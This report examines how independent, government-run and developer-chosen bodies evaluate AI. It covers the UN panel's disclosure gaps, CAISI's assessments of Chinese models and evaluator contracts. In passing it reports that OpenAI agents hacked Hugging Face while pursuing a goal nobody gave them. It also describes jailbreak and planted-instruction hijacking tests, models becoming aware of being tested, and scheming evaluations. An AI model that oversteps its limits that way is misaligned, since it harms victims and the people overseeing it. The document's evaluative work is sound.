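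The writers don't require every source to have passed peer review, because much AI research would be out of date by the time it did. They judge a paper by its originality, its influence and how openly its authors describe their methods and limitations. This makes the report faster to produce but leaves more to the writers' judgement. They are also supposed to show disagreement, and the UK government says the report highlights areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent".

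Two features of the report call for some caution. The British government paid for it and its AI Security Institute has provided the secretariat, so a government with an AI policy is closely involved. The chair, Bengio, also has policy views of his own, and in 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Neither feature makes this a tied body. The mandate doesn't specify a policy conclusion, and the advisory panel includes nominees of governments that want to develop AI quickly and would object to exaggeration. But the report's subject is risk, so it isn't designed to weigh what society would lose by holding AI back. Readers who treat it as an overall verdict on AI will come away more worried than those who read it as a review of dangers.

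### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years from a list that the Secretary-General recommended, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

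The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in its preliminary report that its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel may not consider military uses of AI. Members serve as individuals and have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. They wrote the report in the three months after their first meeting in March 2026, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

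Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. According to Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide it, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone agreed that large technology companies should not influence it, but by his count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and a few industry experts only in its working groups.

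The resolution that created the UN panel left out its rules of procedure because governments couldn't agree on them. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states sets the rules for conflicts of interest, review and approval, whereas the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own while also producing reports.

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had asked the public to trust it without giving them the means to check. The preliminary report names four donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each donation, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's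 declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They also declare interests of their own. Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

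Tucker and colleagues' complaint about disagreement is convincing. The panel's members affirm a "broad consensus", though according to the report no member is expected to endorse every point. (Tucker and colleagues quote this as "no member endorses every point", which makes the consensus sound weaker than the panel claimed.) Readers can't tell which points divided the members, or how many disagreed. The panel does list subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs and how far AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. That list is useful, but it doesn't show what the 40 experts dispute among themselves. The National Academies' practice of printing dissents would fit the panel's mandate better.

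The critics also point out that the panel warns against safety assessments by developers while relying heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, although the panel had few alternatives. Their argument that the report gives too much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophes is less clearly right, because four of its seven subject areas are the economy, human rights and democracy, child safety and personal autonomy, and uses of AI in fields such as health and farming. But the critics are right to ask how the panel chose or ranked its topics, which it never explains.

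In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubts that the mandate can be purely scientific, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. He thinks the report reflects the UN's long-standing assumption that every country should adopt AI. A passage on international talks supports his suspicion. The panel calls for more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and describes a platform based at the UN as "one promising option". This comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel.

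The panel had partly anticipated the worry about UN influence. Three staff members who helped draft the report answer to the panel on its content and to the United Nations University only for administration, an arrangement that Tucker and colleagues don't mention. The report states no such rule for the nine rapporteurs who came from various UN bodies. The UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote, coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says member states had not wanted to give it that role.

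The UN conceded part of the criticism in September 2026, according to the headline of *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, or which way they would have changed it. An investor in AI companies may want people to think AI is safe, while a philanthropist who fears AI may want them to think it is dangerous. Published declarations of interest would have let readers consider these ties in July instead of learning about them from a journalist.

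The panel's members appear to speak freely. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said at an event on 21 September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". That view suits an AI company, but Ressa, who doesn't work for one, made much the same point. Bengio urged people to separate what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

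### What reviewers can't do

An independent review can be trustworthy and still arrive too late. IPCC assessments take six or seven years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans a report every year, with the next due in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. In July 2026 the panel cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks they can complete will be about three to six times as long by the next report.

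The panel can also publish shorter briefs, which get less scrutiny. It released the first in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief concluded that the agents had pursued a goal their developers never gave them, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Two months is quick for a committee of 40, but a company deciding whether to release a model may need an answer within days.

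Reviewers run no tests of their own, so they also depend on what others are willing to reveal. Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report has a right to examine a model before its release. If developers and government testers withhold a result, reviewers can report only that the evidence is missing. The climate reviewers had an easier task, because thousands of scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission.

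The two AI reviews aren't fully independent of each other either. They share a chairman, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims. Their agreement therefore counts as somewhat less than two separate confirmations.

A tied body such as CAISSI can have the access and laboratories that independent reviewers lack, so a government that wants good advice needs both kinds of body. The sensible arrangement is to have the tied body run the tests and let independent reviewers see the full results, including those the public can't see. No such arrangement exists for AI at the international level, and without one the two kinds of body have nearly opposite strengths.

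| Feature | Tied body | Independent scientific review |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Its director or funder sets them, often with the policy in mind | A sponsor or group of governments helps to set them, usually in public |
| Choice of experts | The director can pick people who agree | A separate institution or many governments choose, though industry ties can remain |
| Conflicts of interest | It may disclose nothing | Members usually declare them, but the UN panel has published no declarations |
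| Evidence | It may have secret data and unreleased models | It mostly relies on published research, much of it from developers |
| Its own tests | Often yes | Usually no |
| Checks before publication | Its own staff or the sponsor | Outside experts, except where a new body has yet to set rules |
| Disagreement | The director can leave it out | Rules call for recording it, but a consensus text can hide it |
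| Publication | The sponsor can delay, edit or stop it | The sponsor can't stop it, though governments can cut an IPCC summary |
| Speed | Days to months | Weeks at best, and often years |
| Most useful for | Urgent tests of a particular model, if someone else can check them | Judging what the evidence as a whole supports |

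## Evaluation bodies directed by governments

The US government's AI testing centre can examine models that independent reviewers never see, and it works for an administration that wants the United States to win an AI race. It has published several evaluations of Chinese models, which outsiders can check for signs of that preference.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute signed testing agreements with AI companies and evaluated their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The current name, CAISSI, followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that adopted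 "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, according to Hindustan Times. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence*, dates from 2017, but NIST modified it the day after the order. The newest name is therefore weak evidence of what the centre does.

The change of June 2025 matters more. Lutnick's new mandate, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), combines two kinds of work:

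| Testing and measurement | Promotion of American industry |
|---|---|
| Lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security | Serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government |
| Assess American and "adversary" systems, and the state of international competition | "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" |
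| Look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems | Help to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" |
| Develop guidelines and test methods with other agencies | "evaluate and enhance" American innovation |

The testing tasks aren't entirely neutral either. The centre must look for backdoors in adversaries' systems but isn't asked to do the same for American ones, although the statement elsewhere promises to find vulnerabilities in both. It must also concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This is a sensible priority for a small office, but the dangers that most need testing may be ones nobody has demonstrated yet.

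Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, thinks the earlier institute was the one with an agenda. In July 2025 he said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and made it "a safety model evaluation agency", according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He objected especially to "x-risk evals", which test for dangers to humanity's existence. He wanted NIST to return to standards and the science of measurement, after which companies could run whatever evaluations they liked.

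If Kratsios is right, the Safety Institute may also have been a tied body, in its case tied to a restrictive conclusion. But FedScoop's account gives no example of the institute distorting a finding, so his charge is about its choice of questions. Safety is a fixed goal, like the car safety agency's goal of fewer road deaths, and it may have made the staff readier to look for trouble. But that goal didn't commit the institute to a fixed policy such as a pause, and the institute relied on voluntary agreements with the companies it tested. Kratsios's own government supported some evaluation. In the AI Action Plan it released the day before he spoke, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results.

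Oduro (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*. She argues that the institute neglected bias and discrimination from the start, and that CAISI has stopped addressing them altogether. NIST proposed a working group on society and technology at a workshop in November 2023, but it later became a group on safety and security, so some of the narrowing began under an administration that often spoke about AI safety.

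### What happened to the centre in 2026

Much of what the public knows about the centre's recent history comes from people who would not give their names. Some of it is easier to confirm than the rest:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, within days | Several outlets report the removal, but only unnamed officials give the motive |
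| May | An announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the government's website | Outsiders could see that it had gone, but the White House's instruction to remove it rests on unnamed sources |
| June | Administration officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources, supported by the later lack of reports |
| July | The centre nevertheless issued an assessment of a Chinese model | The document itself |
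| August | Congress began to ask why publication had stopped | The Associated Press, which names no member or committee |
| By November | The White House asked officials at the centre to report to it informally | Two unnamed former officials |

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, an AI company that was then in a dispute with the administration. He held office for four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials thought he was removed because of the dispute, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press reports that his replacement resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Whatever the reason for Burns's removal, it showed his successors that the White House could dismiss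 them within a week of taking office.

The reason for the June instruction is less clear. The Journal's sources said that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing while the government carried out a new executive order on model testing. Cairncross wanted security to count for more in these evaluations. A White House spokeswoman praised his work and said the whole administration was cooperating closely, but in the remarks the story included, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

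This account doesn't fit well with the suspicion that the White House silenced its testers to please the technology industry. OpenAI wanted the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The White House adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, did worry that overzealous testing would slow down new products, but his concern applied to any tester. AI companies may prefer a civilian centre they know to security officials who could hold up a release. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence either way about how tough an examiner the centre was.

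The government also restricted American models during the same months. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Its commitment to winning the race evidently did not rule out caution. But the centre had little say in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The outcome still depended mostly on which advisers could influence the president. An evaluation body can therefore lose its influence even if nobody alters its findings, because officials can decide without it.

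The July assessment is dated 8 July on its cover but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so the centre must have finished it well after the June order. Officials may have made an exception or relaxed the order for a while. Either way, the report they let through was about a Chinese company. A rule that allows results about a rival but blocks results about domestic companies is more suspect than one that blocks both, though one report isn't enough to show that such a selective rule exists.

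### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI released its first major evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The AI Action Plan had ordered it, which means that the question came from a document about American leadership in AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how the centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The main findings were:

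- **Performance:** the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
- **Hijacking:** AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were "12 times more likely" to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.
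- **Jailbreaking:** with a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test used 190 questions, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS.

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) points out that the report itself called the Chinese models "adversary AI".

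NIST's summary is harder to defend than the tests. In its heading on cost, NIST claims that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the evidence below it compares only one American model, GPT-5 mini, with the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5 mini is small and cheap, and a different choice could have reversed the result. According to iHLS, CAISI chose it by matching models on performance rather than size, which is how a sensible buyer would compare them. The comparison still shows only that at least one American model was cheaper.

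The hijacking figure has a different problem, because NIST's summary gives only the multiple and leaves out the underlying percentages, which it does give for jailbreaking. Readers therefore can't tell how often an American agent would follow an attacker's instructions. "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to use the model.

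The propaganda test is one-sided because it measures how far models repeat the false claims of one government. A Chinese institute could design the reverse test and find fault with American models. The centre could answer that a tester would expect problems in Chinese models because their developers work under a government that censors political speech. That is a fair reason to run the test, but not to leave out questions on which American models might do badly.

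Lutnick's conclusion goes furthest beyond the evidence. He presented a risk management judgement as something the tests had found. The measurements may show that DeepSeek's models are easier to misuse, but whether a company should rely on them also depends on the task, the price and the safeguards it can add. For example, a laboratory that runs a DeepSeek model on an isolated computer to sort its own files has little to fear from planted instructions.

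#### A more careful report

The centre's next evaluation in the record is more restrained. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The page contains no statement from Lutnick and no reference to adversaries. Its scores show where the estimate comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
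|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek nearly matches Opus 4.6 in the first three rows and falls well behind in the last three. An evaluator who wanted the Chinese model to look good could report only the first three, and one who wanted it to look bad could report only the last three. CAISI combined these tests and three others into a single score with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes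 that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three times out of four. To estimate the lag, CAISI looked for an American model with a similar score and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

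The result depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, but used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning and three for mathematics. If the weighting applies to the nine tests that DeepSeek took, the three on which it did worst make up half of its score: 20% each for hacking and abstract reasoning, and 10% for PortBench. A different but equally reasonable weighting would probably have produced a shorter lag.

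CAISI had a good reason to rely on those tests. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training, which makes them look more capable than they are. PortBench is private and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are only partly public, so it is harder to score well on them from memory. CAISI also reports that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify this, and they can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built itself.

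Other evidence supports CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical paper that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also cites estimates of about seven months. CAISI's estimate is the highest of these, but not by much. CAISI's page is less fair to DeepSeek when it contrasts this estimate with a lag of about two months, which CAISI infers from DeepSeek's published scores. The page doesn't mention that DeepSeek had conceded a longer lag, which makes the company appear to boast more than it did.

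According to the same page, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This was the opposite of the 2025 result, and unwelcome to a government that wants the world to buy American AI. A body that had fixed its findings in advance would have left this result out.

#### Measurement, question or summary

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also contains both welcome and unwelcome results. CAISI judged that the model, from another Chinese company, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released in June. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it refused none of the tasks that involved building a working software attack.

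Some of CAISI's choices in this assessment favoured the Chinese company. The testers used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they were running the model properly. The comparison of safeguards is less even. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is therefore more useful to someone who plans to download the model than to someone who would use it through Z.ai's website.

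| Evaluation | Finding that suited American policy | Finding that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Chinese models were weaker, dearer and easier to misuse | None among the main findings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | The model was about eight months behind | It was cheaper on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | It was behind the strongest American models and answered more sensitive biology questions | It was probably the best open-weight model, and known hijacking attacks failed |

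On this evidence, the measurements are mostly sound. Outsiders can check many of them because the Chinese models are free to download and several of the tests are public. The 2025 summary was flawed, but the 2026 reports largely corrected the problem. The remaining issue is the choice of question, which the government made when it ordered the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

The hacking results show the effect of that choice most clearly. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 57% of the possible steps towards a working attack on the software behind the Chrome browser, while GLM-5.2 completed 21%. This is good news for the United States if the two countries are in a race, but it also means that the American model is far more dangerous if its safeguards fail. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test, so the results are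 close to a direct measure of what an attacker could do without them. But members of the public have to look for these results in a report about a Chinese model, and that report doesn't cover how well the safeguards on Mythos hold up.

The centre's findings on Chinese models are therefore fairly credible, especially the unwelcome ones, but they can't show how it would treat a bad result for an American company. Outsiders can't say the centre is impartial until they see such a result reported in the same detail.

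### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the world" in AI (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). The task force is a clear example of a tied body because its aim was set before it had assessed anything.

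The president's reasons determine whether the tie also limits what the task force can find. CNN reports that he ranks staying ahead of China above the public's worries about AI, and that he has called fears of AI a "hoax". The task force could report large risks without contradicting his priority on China, but such a report would be embarrassing if he believes the fears are a hoax. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the task force, has taken a more open position, telling senators that when something is "both an opportunity and a threat, you better get your arms around it".

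The task force's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, Hindustan Times reports, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

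It adopted its charter on 15 October and must give Trump a report within 120 days, by around 12 February 2027. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The list as reported has no matching item on the consequences of too little regulation, though the costs of regulation belong in any serious policy review. A reader of the final report should check whether it estimates those costs as carefully as the risks of AI, and whether it keeps the two separate.

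The charter also leaves at least one restrictive option open. It proposes to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders have already warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But the White House says participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first official meeting.

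#### The advisers' study

At that meeting the task force also agreed to commission a separate study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Stan lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". These are serious dangers, but the list leaves out jobs, privacy and discrimination. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was framing AI safety as a national security issue, which would justify secrecy and push aside other harms. The task force's own report may cover some of the omitted subjects, since its remit includes civil liberties.

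The choice of authors is more troubling than the choice of subjects. Sacks and Kratsios co-chair the council, and its members include Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. A finding that advanced AI needs strict limits could cost these three executives' companies a great deal of money. Under the National Academies' rules, all three would probably have a conflict of interest, and the academies would have to exclude them or explain publicly why they could not.

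The two chairmen have a different kind of stake. Kratsios has already dismissed tests for existential risk as a mistake, and he is one of the two officials to whom senior CAISSI staff would report. Sacks has warned against overzealous testing, and he will both help write the study and sit with the task force that receives it. The published accounts of the study don't mention the independent peer review that the Red Book's committee recommended.

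None of this determines what the study will find. "Model control" could cover AI systems that escape their developers' supervision, which is close to the danger Kratsios dismissed in 2025. If his council concludes that this danger is serious, that finding will deserve extra weight because it goes against his earlier view. The council includes outsiders, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balance and open meetings should apply to it.

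The task force has meanwhile begun to repeat its own government's findings. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. Afterwards the White House announced that the two sides had "reiterated the government's assessment" of recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the codes that protect digital information. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the assessment is that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may well be true, but the wording doesn't rule out a threat that is immediate but limited, or widespread but a few years away. CNA's report also doesn't identify who made the assessment or on what evidence, and the companies that made the discoveries are not reliable judges of how harmless the discoveries are.

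### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same work as the American centre with far more money. The size of the difference depends on which article one reads. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. The two figures agree once one checks what each article counted:

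| Source | American budget | Ratio | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million a year from Congress | 8 times | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million two-year loan | Almost 6 times | Just under $90 million |

Both therefore imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer adds that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Transformer may not be neutral here, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, takes an interest in AI safety policy, but the Associated Press has no such connection and reports an even wider gap.

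The British government has also changed its institute's name and remit to suit its priorities. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and announced that the institute would concentrate on national security and crime. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in Oduro). CAISI's remit narrowed in a similar way four months later. Because the British government announced the limit publicly, readers know that a lack of findings about bias from the institute doesn't mean there is no bias.

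OpenAI's recently published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, the American centre, according to Transformer. This suggests that a government body can look for faults in the most important models and have its findings published.

The comparison has limits. The companies published those documents and decided what to include, so outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI found other problems. CAISI may also have found faults and reported them privately, as its orders since June would require. A British official who criticises an American model puts few British jobs at risk. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek have the same weakness, because both institutes have been candid about foreign companies. A detailed and critical British report on a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be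 stronger evidence of impartiality.

UK AISI has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. These ties are at least as close as the informal reporting line that worries CAISSI's critics. But UK AISI has a steady budget and a much larger staff than CAISSI, and its test results still reach the public. Those differences probably matter more to its record than its closeness to the government.

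### The case for working close to power

The British example supports the argument that evaluators can have more influence when they are close to government, a point that people worried about independence tend to overlook. An evaluator that keeps its distance may produce excellent reports that no minister reads. Nobody in Washington is legally required to listen to CAISSI, and officials with better access to the president made the decision to restrict Mythos. An evaluator with direct access to the people making such decisions might prevent a bad mistake.

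Closeness to the White House can also bring money and access to models. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine *City Journal*, argued that CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity. Companies have more reason to give an unreleased model to an office that the president supports, especially while the law doesn't require them to. An office that offends the White House may lose both access to models and the funding to test them.

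Secrecy is also sometimes necessary. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help criminals before the developer could fix the fault. Some tests also depend on secret intelligence about real attackers, and officials who can see it may design better tests than a university laboratory could.

These are good arguments for letting testers talk to the White House, but weaker ones for letting the White House decide what they publish. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations. The security case for the June halt is also hard to reconcile with the July report, in which the centre publicly disclosed that a free Chinese model refused none of the requests to build a software attack. Attackers could use that information too. The centre presumably judged that the warning would help defenders more, and the same could be true of a warning about an American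 model.

The centre hasn't received the promised money either. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million, the limit set by the House Appropriations Committee. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the British institute seems to have. Transformer wrote in July that the second bill had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

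The smaller bill could help the centre's independence more than its budget. It would write the centre's role into law, so a future secretary could no longer abolish or redefine the centre with a press release. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with safety.

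Moving the centre to the Energy Department would bring some practical benefits, such as access to the department's supercomputers, but would leave it just as closely tied to the president's policy. The energy secretary also hand-picked five climate sceptics in 2025. A director with a fixed term, whom the White House couldn't dismiss within days, would protect the centre more than a move would. So would a rule requiring it to publish a short result for every model it tests, American or Chinese, by a date set before the test, and to explain any delay on security grounds to Congress in writing.

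## Evaluators chosen and paid by AI developers

An AI company can't choose or dismiss the government officials who test its models. Most other outside evaluators work at the company's invitation, and it may also pay them. A company that has already set a launch date is in a similar position to a minister who has ruled out regulation. The company can steer the evaluation without changing the results, by choosing the evaluator, the question, the version of the model, the level of access, the time allowed and the terms of publication.

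### Six choices that shape an evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* points out, and they announce their choices. This doesn't show that they pick lenient evaluators, and some evaluators they picked have published unwelcome findings. But companies can also choose when to be reviewed, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect good results.

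A developer can narrow the scope of an outside evaluation. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers didn't intend. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed instead that METR would look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI described the agreed scope as "less expansive" in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

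The version of the model that evaluators test matters because a finished model may hide behavior that an earlier version revealed. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which found that the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator who receives only one version can't see such a change. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, show which versions evaluators received, but not whether the developer chose those versions to look good. For GPT-5.6 Sol's card, Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage alongside recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a "substantially higher risk" of catastrophic scheming than in those models. This comparison is useful, but a model that is no worse than its predecessors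 can still be dangerous.

The best evidence of limits on access comes from the evaluators themselves. Apollo has disclosed that OpenAI will select which employees it can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI will presumably decide for itself which of these reasons applies.

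Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding results on "razor-thin" timelines, but the time allowed varies widely. Under recent agreements with OpenAI, Transluce gets six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, while a team of six from Apollo gets four months. A short evaluation may address a narrow question, so readers can't judge much from its length without knowing what the evaluators had to leave unfinished.

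A contract seen by Reuters confirms the last kind of control, with wording that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Companies put similar clauses in ordinary supplier contracts, but ordinary suppliers don't report on whether their customers are dangerous. The details that show how risky a model is may also be useful to a rival, so a developer can often give an honest commercial reason for removing them.

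### A paid benchmark: FrontierMath

Payment can damage a test's credibility even if nobody finds fault with the test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

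Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding either. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Six contributors told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

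Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted the mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders could not check whether it had. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run the test itself.

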